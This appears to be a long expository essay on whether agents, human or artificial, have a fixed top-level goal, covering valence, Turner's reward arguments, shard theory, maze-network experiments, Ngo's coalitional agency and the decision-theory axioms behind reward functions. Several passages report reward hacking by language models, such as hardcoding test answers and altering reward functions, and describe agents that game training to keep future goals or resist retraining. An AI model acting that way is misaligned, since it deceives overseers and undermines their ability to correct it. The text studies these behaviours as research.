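Suppose you think of opening the window. Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, proposes that a single brain signal, which he calls valence, determines what happens next. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and may lead to action or further thoughts. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and another takes its place.

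The valence of a thought comes from inborn drives and from learning. In Byrnes's example, one part of the brain generates the thought of eating a slice of cake. Learned assessors then predict what the thought will lead to, in terms such as a sweet taste or a pain in the arm, which simpler inborn circuits can use even though they have no representation of cakes or birthdays. The inborn circuits combine these predictions with drives such as hunger, curiosity and the desire for status to give the thought a single valence. In an artificial version, the formula could be as simple as a weighted average. When you eat the cake, the actual taste corrects the assessors' predictions, much as *r* − V corrected the robot's scores.

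Because the circuits combine several predictions, changing the weights on those predictions can immediately change what the agent wants, without any new learning. For example, when you feel sick, even the thought of cake is unpleasant. Byrnes's design can therefore keep a common scale while the agent's priorities change from hour to hour.

The agent's experiences don't fully determine what it comes to want. Byrnes says that, as a first approximation, the thought that is active when a reward arrives gets the credit, so someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may credit hard work or lucky underwear. Some of the rules for giving credit seem to be inborn. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with vomiting.

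Byrnes concludes that preferences are over thoughts. A thought may include an outcome, an action and a plan, but it always leaves something out, and how we picture an option affects how much we like it. He imagines a prize-winner choosing between two sets of plates at a time. Offered five lovely plates or the same five plus ten ugly ones, the winner takes the larger set because the extra plates are free. Offered the larger set or five ordinary plates, the winner notices the ugly ones and takes the ordinary plates. Offered the ordinary plates or the five lovely ones, the winner takes the lovely ones, which makes the preferences circular. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this exact experiment, and he expects intelligent agents to resolve circular preferences when they notice them.

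The claim seems to blur the distinction between final goals, which we want for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which we want as means. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out only because he wanted to look at Twitter. Later he found himself reaching for the phone without knowing why. The reaching had acquired a value of its own, as the robot's lift ride did. Byrnes originally concluded that the brain makes no deep distinction between final and instrumental preferences. In January 2026 he withdrew that passage, saying everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant.

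The example still supports a narrower point. A learned score doesn't record why an act has its score, so an agent that only had scores couldn't tell its means from its ends. An agent that can think "take out the phone and look at Twitter" represents the connection between the two acts, and can drop the means when it no longer serves the end. People evidently use learned scores and also represent how their means serve their ends.

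Byrnes presents all this as his own view, not as settled neuroscience. Part of it has wider support. Carruthers reports in *On Valence* that researchers increasingly regard valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions in people and other animals. Byrnes's claim also covers explicit reasoning.

### What selects the agent, the scores and the acts

In discussions of reward, "selection" can refer to evolution or training selecting an agent, to reward shaping the agent's scores, or to the agent using those scores to select an act. Suppose a company tests twenty versions of the parcel robot and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints. That robot's rewards come from docking and delivering. When its battery runs low, it compares scores of 1.75 and −0.625 and docks. The company used complaints to select the robot, though the robot may never have represented a complaint. Dockings and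 deliveries shaped the robot's scores, and it used those scores to select the act.

The same distinctions apply to people. Evolution favoured ancestors who found sweet food rewarding, because it usually contained energy. A child learns to like particular foods because their sweet taste is rewarding. Years later, a learned liking leads an adult to order a diet drink that contains almost no energy. Silver and colleagues similarly suggest that natural selection may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an inborn reward signal explains how it develops into an adult's.

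We can see the difference between learning and acting without appealing to evolution. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) points out that the two are completely separate in an agent that stops training before people use it. The agent still selects acts after that, but no reward changes it. People learn and act at the same time, which makes the two processes easier to confuse.

Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't try to have as many as possible. So we can't infer that an agent pursues whatever it was selected for. Ruthenis's argument that training would produce an agent aimed at R needs a reason to think that artificial training would match an agent's goals to what it was selected for more closely than evolution did.

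### Being trained on reward and wanting it

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning won't, in general, have reward as their main goal. The opposite inference is especially tempting with reward because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

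Turner imagines a person who trains an AI to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as those for recognising rubbish and moving the arm. Later the AI becomes clever enough to understand the button. It could press the button itself, but its training has only given it tendencies concerned with rubbish. Like Gandhi refusing the pill, it may even have a reason to avoid the button, because it can foresee that pressing it would turn it into an agent that presses buttons and leaves the floor dirty.

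On this account, a reward is more like a training schedule than a statement of what is good. Trainers often add rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning, although they don't value those steps in themselves.

Turner also responds to the argument from mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the behaviour with the highest reward. The proofs assume that the agent tries every possible act, which would soon destroy a real agent. If they applied to people, someone who would find a drug enormously rewarding would inevitably cross the world to get it. Byrnes makes a related point about cocaine, which he has never taken. He knows it would produce intense feelings, but the thought of taking it hardly moves him, because reading about a reward doesn't train his assessors the way experiencing it would.

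The parcel robot is a hard case for Turner, because its scores are estimates of reward. Suppose a panel in the basement adds 10 to the robot's reward whenever something bumps into it. Until the robot touches the panel, its score for going there is 0, and it keeps docking and delivering. One accidental bump raises the score to 5, which is higher than the score for docking can ever be, so the robot will keep going back. Even an agent that chooses by estimated reward may therefore ignore the largest reward available until it first encounters that reward. Turner advises keeping a reward button away from an AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

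### Would a cleverer agent learn to want reward?

A commenter on Turner's essay objected that rewards are never perfect. When the reward doesn't match the task, an agent that does whatever it expects to be rewarded for will get more reward than one that tries to do the task, so gradient descent should favour the reward-seeker over time. The commenter also thought Turner's reasoning would rule out learning that has already happened. If training can only strengthen what a system already computes, it is hard to see how GPT-3, an early large language model, got from word statistics to meanings.

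Turner replied that this explains why we might expect gradient descent to reach a certain result, but not the steps by which it would get there. An agent also influences what it learns from. Suppose an agent has learned to value raspberries, which give it a reward of 1, and a maze contains a blueberry that would give it a reward of 100. If the agent understands that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, it can stay out of the maze and keep valuing raspberries.

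Another commenter found this agent implausible because it can predict how training would change it but does not use its ability to predict reward. The commenter said that EfficientZero, a learning program that plans ahead using a model of its surroundings, would take the blueberry. Similarly, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the writer gwern told Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

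Turner's essay is mainly about methods that directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act, without planning. He expected similar conclusions for many agents that plan, but accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that calculates which plan will bring the most reward, would probably optimise reward. A program written to predict the reward from every plan and pick the plan with the highest prediction pursues predicted reward by design. Turner's argument is strongest where reward appears only in training and the agent has to pick up its aims from whatever it was doing when it was rewarded.

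Language models have provided a new test of this view. They often engage in reward hacking, earning a high reward in ways their developers didn't intend. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that, on one set of prompts, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original wording, 70% after adding "Please do not reward hack", and 95% after asking for only the methods the designer likely intended. This looks like evidence that the models want reward.

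Turner disagreed in December 2025. He argued that a model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass every test has found an unintended solution to its task, which differs from trying to raise the reward number itself. He cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged the company's model Claude to alter its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

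But Turner also gave up one of his earlier arguments. In 2022 he thought an agent would form its main values before it knew what reward was. A language model, however, is trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before its training with rewards begins, so that later training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one without special encouragement. He would count himself wrong if a system trained in the ordinary way tried to influence its own reward signal and chose higher reward over completing the task in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks.

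This only partly answers the original objection. Turner is right that training on reward doesn't by definition make reward the goal. But an agent that cares about passing tests by any means may cause much the same trouble as one that cares about reward, so his distinction isn't very reassuring in that case. Low rates of tampering also can't establish what a model is aiming at, because a model that wants reward might not think of tampering, or might hold back because it expects to be caught.

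As with the signature-collecting robot, good performance in training doesn't settle the matter either. In Mallen and Shlegeris's simplified model of training, an agent could earn the maximum reward because it wanted reward, or because it wanted something in the distant future and needed to get through training first. It could also have a patchwork of narrower motives that each happened to earn reward in particular circumstances. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how an agent's motives might change when it reflects on them.

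Some tests could distinguish these agents. For example, developers could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful, when it knows they will retrain it if it accepts. An agent that wants reward would accept, while one that wants to keep its influence after training would refuse.

Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that a very fine patchwork of motives would last. Each new setting would expose gaps, and training would then strengthen broader motives that work everywhere, such as wanting reward. But they think a coarser patchwork is quite plausible, because developers may use only a handful of reward functions. An agent could then earn full reward with one motive for each function.

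## The view that many values can share control without an overall goal

An agent with the coarse patchwork of motives that Mallen and Shlegeris describe would have several goals and nothing above them. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think people are like this. In 2022 they proposed shard theory, which holds that learning from rewards gives a person or an AI many separate influences on choice, called shards, each active only in some circumstances. They think human values are made of shards.

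### How rewards could leave many values behind

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the person's brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, and those thoughts later come more readily in similar circumstances. In another of Pope and Turner's examples, a baby that has often drunk juice acquires an influence in favour of plans that lead to juice. Pope and Turner describe influences that are active at the same time as bidding. The juice influence bids for plans that lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that don't, and all the bids together determine the choice.

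The parcel robot with a table of scores had one number for each act, which estimated the total reward. In shard theory, no part of the agent has to estimate that total. A robot rewarded both for deliveries and for letting visitors pass might learn one tendency that is strong near a numbered door and another that is strong near a visitor. In most corridors only one is active. When a visitor is standing in front of room 109, both are active, and the robot's behaviour depends on how strong each one is there.

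Shard theory doesn't precisely define a shard. One reader asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether neurons can move from one shard to another. He or she hoped someone would work out the mathematics. Another reader thought that most of the theory's true claims had already appeared in research that models a mind as several agents.

### Pope's answer to nostalgebraist

Pope used similar ideas to answer nostalgebraist's question about why people expect a fixed goal. He objected to the assumption that goals are separate items that an agent either has or lacks. In his view, a learning system has something closer to a continuous distribution over possible goals, which depends strongly on the situation and changes as the system encounters new situations. Pope thinks looking for a person's one true set of values is as mistaken as looking for the one "true" value of a bell curve.

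On this view an agent can have good reason to acquire new goals, which the example of Gandhi and the pill seems to rule out. Suppose someone has ordinary values, such as being kind and not stealing, and has to choose between two charities. Those values give little guidance, so the person considers classical utilitarianism, which recommends whatever produces the most happiness. But utilitarianism also has implications for kindness and stealing, where the old values already work well. Pope describes a negotiation in which the person looks for cases where the new value conflicts with the old ones, then amends it, restricts it to questions like the one about charity, or rejects it. He thinks people do roughly this in moral philosophy, and that many learning systems would do the same. If so, an agent can judge a new goal by the goals it already has, without a fixed goal above them.

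nostalgebraist had hoped that an AGI might be open to persuasion. Pope agreed that it would probably be uncertain about its own values, but he thought we were less likely to talk round an AGI that was much cleverer than us.

Pope also conceded that an agent with many values could come to act as if it had a utility function. Its values can negotiate with each other for better trade-offs, and he thinks that if they were rational enough, they would settle on a policy that nobody could improve for one value without making it worse for another. But the agent might not store the utility function anywhere, so the function could still be only a description of how the agent acts. Thane Ruthenis goes further than Pope and expects systems of negotiating values to develop into agents with a single goal.

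### Cheese or the corner

Supporters of shard theory looked for evidence in a small neural network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so a network that aimed for the corner would have done nearly as well as one that aimed for the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied what the trained network did when the cheese was somewhere else.

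Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the path. An agent that only counted steps to the cheese would ignore the straight-line distance, because it can't walk through walls. They concluded that the network had several goals and that the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

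Mini and colleagues then altered the network's internal activity. About halfway through its calculations, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, and 11 of those grids tracked the position of the cheese. Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers often drew the mouse towards a place where there was no cheese. They also recorded how the presence of cheese changed all the numbers, and when they subtracted that change while the mouse was moving, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. A similar edit made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, and the two edits did not interfere with each other when combined. This is what we would expect if partly separate processes drew the mouse to the cheese and to the corner.

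But one reader questioned whether the grid in which the researchers had changed that single number was part of a motive, since it might only record where the cheese is. Moving a shop on someone's map changes where they walk, but not what they want to buy. The edits also worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese change didn't make the mouse keener on cheese, and subtracting the corner change didn't make it avoid the corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (March 2023), the forum post that first reported the work, also warns against counting exactly two goals. The researchers had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first treated mazes that didn't fit as exceptions.

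A later experiment tested whether goals from early training survive further training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a particular kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on a second object. They tested each agent on every pair of 24 objects, using 100 mazes for each pair. The agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second object didn't have them.

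A simplified version of Brown and Young's mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose training raises the values of an object's colour and shape equally until the whole object is worth 2. After training on red crosses, red is worth 1 and a cross is worth 1. The trainers then switch to red rings. A red ring is already worth 1 because it is red, so training adds only 1 more, which raises red to 1.5 and a ring from 0 to 0.5. If black is worth nothing, the agent will now prefer a black cross, at 1, to a black ring, at 0.5, even though it was most recently trained on rings. Its preference for crosses survived because the second round of training contained no crosses, so nothing lowered their value.

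This supports the claim that training can leave several values behind. But Brown and Young also gave each object a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time on pairs not used to fit the scores. So an agent whose values come from different stages of training can still choose much as if it were comparing everything on one scale. The test couldn't rule out the kind of shift that Mini and colleagues found, because each score averages over many mazes. An agent that preferred crosses when they were near and rings when crosses were far away would get middling scores for both. And because Brown and Young fitted the scores to behaviour, the scores don't show that the networks contain a common scale.

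### Why separate values might not merge

Even if training leaves an intelligent agent with many values, the agent might reduce them to one. Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, takes this possibility seriously in an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*. He discusses an argument that the goals of more intelligent AIs will become more and more systematic, until the AIs only maximise some simple thing. He suggests that the AIs might prevent this, because most agents have reason to protect their goals. Defenders of wrapper-minds use the same premise to explain why a single goal would last. The premise applies equally to an agent with five goals, which would lose four of them by keeping only one.

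The agent could instead take a weighted average of its five goals. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, if several agents that maximise expected utility combine into a larger agent of the same kind, then under fairly natural assumptions the larger agent must maximise a weighted average of their utilities. In 2025 Ngo argued that this is too inflexible. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible. Let *x* be Alice's share of the cake, 1 − *x* Bob's share, and *w* the weight given to Alice's utility. The combined agent then maximises

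*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*) = (1 − *w*) + (2*w* − 1)*x*

No weight *w* makes the combined agent prefer an equal split. The best result is for Alice to get the whole cake if *w* is above 0.5, and for Bob to get it if *w* is below 0.5. If *w* is exactly 0.5, all divisions are equally good, so even the smallest bribe could decide which one the agent chooses.

A commenter replied that Alice and Bob shouldn't mind. If neither knows in advance whose cakes will be cheaper to provide, they can agree to give everything to the person whose cakes turn out to be cheaper, and both can expect more cake than if they shared equally. If each extra slice matters less to them than the last, a weighted average will usually give some cake to both. Ngo agreed, but pointed out that the first deal gives Alice a reason to lie about the costs and the loser a reason to back out.

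His reply is convincing for people and countries, but it less clearly applies inside a single mind. The parcel robot's charging routine can't lie to its delivery routine, but it could learn to bid too high if each routine learned from its own rewards and the strongest bid always won.

Ngo therefore proposes that the parts of an agent agree on a procedure instead of a shared goal, and that each part should do best by following the procedure honestly. For example, two people can share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece. For choosing between plans, Ngo favours an auction in which the winning part pays its bid and receives the reward. A charging routine that expects a reward of 2 has no reason to bid 3, because winning would leave it 1 worse off.

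Ngo prefers that an agent choose what to value by a vote in which it picks one ballot at random and follows it. Suppose the robot's delivery and charging routines have one vote each, and each rates its own plan at 1 and the other's at 0. If each votes for its own plan, each gets 0.5 on average. If there is a socket outside room 109, and both routines rate a trip there at 0.8, they both do better if they both vote for that trip. Random ballots can therefore encourage compromise, but Ngo acknowledges that they also reward a part of the agent for starting with an extreme position to win larger concessions.

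Ngo calls these ideas vague and tentative. *Hierarchical Agency* claims that, as far as its author knows, there is still no good mathematics for agents made up of other agents. The author wants a theory in which the whole is the same type of thing as its parts. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent.

### Goals as pictures of what an agent wants

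In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), Ngo proposed a different account of what a goal is. It builds on the idea of a world-model, an agent's internal picture of how the world is. A goal-model is the same kind of picture, but of how the agent wants the world to be.

Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow". They assign a number to every possible state of the world, so they usually depend on fairly simple features that we can evaluate in almost any state, such as how much people consume or how well off they are. Goal-models are "local but deep". An architect who wants to build a great cathedral may have a detailed idea of how all its parts should fit together, but be unable to score a mediocre cathedral or decide whether a 60% chance of one design is better than a 40% chance of another. Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions to ask, because great architects keep moving towards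 their ideal and refuse to compromise.

The example shows that someone can have a rich goal without a complete scale for measuring everything else. But it is less helpful when compromise is unavoidable. If the money runs out and the architect can finish only the tower or the windows, a picture of a cathedral with both doesn't settle which to give up.

Some programs use a model to choose actions without having a utility function. A commenter on Ngo's essay described decision transformers, which can learn from records of games. The program predicts the next move of a player who will eventually win, then makes that move. It plays reasonably well but doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win.

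Ngo also borrows a distinction between selection and control from the AI researcher Abram Demski. Roughly, an agent selects when it evaluates several options and picks one, and it controls when it keeps correcting its course. A rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course and adjusts, without calculating how bad it would be to miss on each side. Ngo thinks a chief executive can steer a company in much the same way. But a school student who wants to be a chief executive is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and first has to select a plan. One reader disagreed with this use of the distinction because the student can try only one career. A dancer who learns six dances and lets a coach pick the best is a clearer case of selection.

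Control carries out what an agent has selected, but Ngo suggests that selection itself depends on a further control process, which maintains a person's identity. People who think of themselves as successful choose goals and plans that fit that idea, and avoid looking at evidence against it. The outermost control loop in a person would then keep their identity steady, as a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady.

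This could bring back something much like a fixed top-level goal. One commenter suggested that people choose identities that fit the ones they already have, starting from what their brains found rewarding. Some people keep an established identity even under torture. Whether it counts as a fixed goal depends on whether anything in the person can still change it. For most people something can, such as becoming a parent or losing a faith.

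Much of the proposal is still informal. Ngo admits that he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is. He suspects it consists of many smaller models that sometimes conflict, and he compares it to a parliament, where the interesting part is how the members reach a compromise. He hopes most of these conflicts can be resolved locally, without an overall measure of the models' inconsistency, but he doesn't explain how.

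### Managed and unmanaged goals

Later that month, the pseudonymous writer plex replied to Ngo by proposing to replace the distinction between terminal (or final) and instrumental goals with one between unmanaged and managed goals. Suppose you want caffeine and decide to make coffee, but the machine is broken, so you have tea instead. The part of you that was trying to get coffee has to give up, or it might send you to a distant café. The part that wants caffeine manages the coffee-seeking part and can restrict what it considers, change it or shut it down. An unmanaged goal has nothing above it that can do this.

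Management comes in degrees, and plex thinks too much of it makes a part less capable, because blocking a few unwanted ideas tends to block many useful ones too. A commenter observed that several goals could manage one another without an overall agent.

Other readers doubted that people contain several agents at all. One said it feels more as though a single process works out how to achieve things, and the goal controlling it changes. In this reader's view, usually only one goal is in control at a time, while the others remain active as a check against actions that would be too bad for them. A second reader, who had worked in computational cognitive neuroscience, agreed, saying that many goals compete for attention but the brain can carry out only one piece of strategic planning at a time, so the goals don't produce strategies against each other.

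A third reader found this hard to believe, having often had the sense of "scheming against myself". Someone else had wanted to save money but also wanted pizza, and felt tempted to buy it quickly, before noticing the cost. That temptation may not require any scheming, because the person could have learned to buy quickly if doing so had led to pizza before. So people may well have only one planner, which usually serves one goal at a time. But this doesn't imply a fixed top-level goal, because the planner can serve saving in the morning and pizza in the evening.

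### Whether the rules amount to an arbiter

If goals take turns, something has to determine which one acts next. Shards that bid need a rule for turning their bids into one action, and Ngo's voters need a rule for counting votes. Engineers who build modular learners, which combine the proposals of several learners into one action, have to supply such rules explicitly. A critic can therefore object that this view removes the overall goal but keeps an overall mechanism.

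The critic is right that the rules are an arbiter, since they settle which goal controls behaviour. There may even be a single arbiter, if every conflict goes to the same auction. Some of the proposals also involve a common scale. To find the strongest bid, an auction must measure a bid for juice and a bid for a friend's company in the same currency. But neither cutting and choosing nor a committee whose members have vetoes requires a shared measure of value, and random ballots need only each voter's first choice.

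Supporters of shared control can accept all this and reply that a procedure, such as the robot's rule of following the highest bid, is not a goal. Ngo emphasises that the parts of an agent may have goals and beliefs, but the procedure just turns what they want into a decision. We can't predict whether a robot that draws ballots at random will deliver parcels, charge its battery or do something else until we know which parts are voting. Different kinds of decision could also have different rules, and some of the rules might belong to the competing parts themselves. One person who answered nostalgebraist imagined parts that prefer to give way to others in certain conditions, as the robot's delivery routine might when the battery is low.

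The critic can ask what determines which rules the agent uses. Ngo answers that the parts could bargain over them, but bargaining needs rules too. In practice, the first rules would come from evolution, training or a programmer, which stops the regress. This doesn't bring back a fixed goal, because a rule left by training can settle conflicts even if nothing in the agent wants its results.

The rules might not last, however. One commenter suggested that the parts could choose a leader at random, and that the agent would then pursue only the leader's goal. Ngo accepted that shared control can collapse like this, just as countries often fall into dictatorship, but thought that those countries tend to be overtaken by others that don't. This gives some reason to expect shared control to survive among countries, but nobody has shown that the same kind of competition would favour it in minds.

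Shared control is also hard to recognise. Another commenter pointed out that a single agent could choose to listen to several advisers and do whatever their coalition would endorse. It might behave exactly like a real coalition for years. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether anything in the agent could dismiss an adviser whose advice no longer suited it.

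## Whether consistent choice requires a single scale of value

An agent whose parts vote, bid or hold vetoes might choose inconsistently and lose out as a result. The central theorem in decision theory's account of consistent choice seems to favour a single scale, because it shows that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as though it were maximising a utility function. Critics of shared control can therefore argue that an agent without a common scale must break one of the conditions, and that breaking it will leave the agent worse off. This argument is convincing for some of the conditions but weak for others.

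### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem, which concerns preferences between prospects, in the 1940s. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of an on-time parcel and a 30% chance of a stranded robot.

The conditions are called axioms. Completeness means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Independence means that its preference between two prospects stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two coins. Both give you chocolate on tails, but on heads the first gives you an apple and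 the second a banana. If you prefer apples to bananas, you should prefer the first coin, whatever chance of heads the two coins share. The last axiom, continuity, means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

The numbers come from the break-even points, such as the parcel robot's 10 for an on-time parcel, 6 for a late one and 0 for being stranded. The 10 and 0 are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the robot is indifferent between a late parcel and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, so the late parcel lies 60% of the way up any such scale. According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there are numbers like these whose probability-weighted averages rank every prospect as the agent does.

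Because these numbers come from the robot's choices, the theorem shows only that the robot chooses as if it were using them. The theorem also applies to one set of preferences at a time. An agent could satisfy the axioms today and again tomorrow with quite different preferences, so the theorem is no evidence for a fixed top-level goal.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The theorem does not show that breaking an axiom harms an agent. Philosophers argue for this with money pumps, which are sequences of offers that lead the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

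Byrnes's imaginary prize-winner has circular preferences. The winner prefers the five lovely plates (A) to the ordinary plates (B), B to the larger set with the ugly plates (C), and C to A. A winner who has A would pay a dealer one cent to swap it for C, another cent to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The winner would then have the same five plates and three cents less, and the dealer could start again.

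The trick would fail if the winner knew that all three offers were coming. The winner would foresee paying for the last swap, and so would realize that accepting the second offer meant ending up with A after paying three cents in total. It would be better to refuse the second offer and keep C, having paid only one cent.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, avoids this problem by putting the payment first. The dealer announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the matter. The first is to keep A for a cent, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. A winner who reached the third offer would take C. The choice at the second offer is therefore between B and C, and the winner would take B. The choice at the first offer is then between A less a cent and B. The winner prefers A to B by more than a cent and so pays, although refusing all three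 offers would have kept A for nothing. If the preferences survive small changes in price, Gustafsson can lengthen the sequence until the winner pays more than a million dollars in advance.

This is a good argument against circular preferences but a much weaker one for a common scale, because an agent can avoid going in circles without one. For example, a robot might always choose the prospect with the lowest chance of hurting someone, and consider delivery times only to break ties. It would prefer a late parcel with no risk of injury to an on-time parcel with any risk, however small, so it violates continuity. But it satisfies the other three axioms, and it never pays to return to where it started. Gustafsson defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality, but for continuity finds only an argument that is "almost a money-pump argument".

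Under the robot's rule, delivery times would hardly ever affect its choice, because two routes rarely carry exactly the same risk. This gives designers a practical reason to want a common scale, but it doesn't make the robot inconsistent.

### From preferences to rewards

A reinforcement learner needs more than a utility for each outcome, because it receives rewards as it goes along. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. The hypothesis is about goals, unlike Silver and colleagues' later claim, which was about abilities. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers.

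Here, a goal is a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and acts. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility. We can then define the reward for each step as how much that step raises the history's utility. But the reward for docking might then depend on everything the robot has done since it was first switched on, so calculating it would require a complete record. In practice, designers want a reward that depends only on the latest step.

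Bowling and colleagues show that this requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let *t* be a step, and let *t*·A be the history in which *t* comes first and A follows. The axiom requires that putting *t* in front of any two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by the same factor γ(*t*), which is between 0 and 1:

u(*t*·A) − u(*t*·B) = γ(*t*)[u(A) − u(B)]

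If γ(*t*) is 1, the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely histories has to wait for *t*. To find the reward, let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and give it a utility of 0. If we write *r*(*t*) for the utility of the step *t* alone, the equation becomes, for any history *h*,

u(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)u(*h*)

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Suppose a delivery earns 1, docking earns 2 and the discount factor γ is always 0.9. Delivering and then docking is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the robot has to take the lift first, which earns nothing, the trip is worth 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52. Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward of this kind exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms, and formalized the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

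A simple preference can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the office manager wants to spread the wear on the carpets, so the robot should use a different corridor in the afternoon than in the morning. After a morning in the left corridor, it should prefer the right. The axiom then implies that an afternoon on the right has a higher utility than one on the left. But after a morning on the right, it should prefer the left, which implies the opposite. No reward that depends only on the afternoon's step can satisfy the manager.

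The usual repair is to include a record of the morning's corridor in the afternoon's step. The same repair works for some cautious goals. Suppose a robot receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the number it received, its total is always 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average will want the robot to choose the opposite, which it can do only if it remembers the first number. In the corridor case, the manager's wish fits on one scale, with 1 for using both corridors and 0 for using the same one twice. The fifth axiom only determines whether we can divide that scale into rewards for single steps without keeping a record.

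This theorem also gives an as-if description. Bowling and colleagues show how to calculate the rewards from an agent's preferences. For example, if its choices imply that docking once is worth 2 and docking twice is worth 3.8, the second docking adds 1.8, so γ must be 0.9. An observer could in this way calculate a complete reward function for an agent that had never received a reward.

### What a single reward can leave out

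David Abel, one of Bowling's co-authors, later explained in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) that a designer who writes down a reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms. He and his colleagues recommend that designers ask each time whether the goal should obey them, and that they be open to other ways of describing goals.

A goal with a limit is a common example of one that doesn't obey them. Suppose the robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while causing no more than two complaints a day on average. Plan A delivers 10 parcels with one complaint. Plan B delivers 20 with three complaints, which is over the limit, so the robot prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot follows its chosen plan or plan C, which delivers five parcels with no complaints. If it chooses B, it will average 12.5 parcels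 and 1.5 complaints. That is within the limit and more than the 7.5 parcels it would average with A, so the robot now prefers B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that such goals fall outside the reward hypothesis.

Whether the robot loses anything depends on how it applies the limit. If it starts counting afresh after the coin toss, it will choose B beforehand and then, when B comes up, pay to switch to A, which it could have chosen for free. If it keeps counting from before the toss, it has no reason to switch.

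Peter Vamplew and colleagues make a broader case against scalar (single-number) rewards in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They are replying to Silver and colleagues, who had suggested that one reward could be a weighted combination of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that an agent that maximizes a weighted sum can never choose some reasonable compromises. For example, suppose a robot can take three routes, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and quietness. If the two weights add up to 1, one of the first two routes always has a weighted total of at least 5, while the third has a total of 4. The robot will never take the third route, even in an office where people need it to be both reasonably quick and reasonably quiet.

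This problem comes from adding the scores together, and other ways of combining them into a single number avoid it. If the designers gave each route the lower of its two scores, the third route would win by 4 to 0. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument about strict priorities, like those of the robot that puts avoiding injuries first, because no single number can represent them.

They also argue that an agent with several rewards can adapt faster when its priorities change. Suppose a robot can take one route that allows eight deliveries with three complaints, or another that allows six with one. If a complaint counts half as much as a delivery, the first route scores 6.5 and the second 5.5. If the building becomes a hospital and a complaint counts twice as much as a delivery, the first scores 2 and the second 4. A robot that has kept separate records of deliveries and complaints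 can change routes immediately, while one that has learned only the total scores has to learn them again. But the robot with separate records still compares the routes on a common scale, as Byrnes's design does when its priorities change.

### Options that an agent doesn't rank

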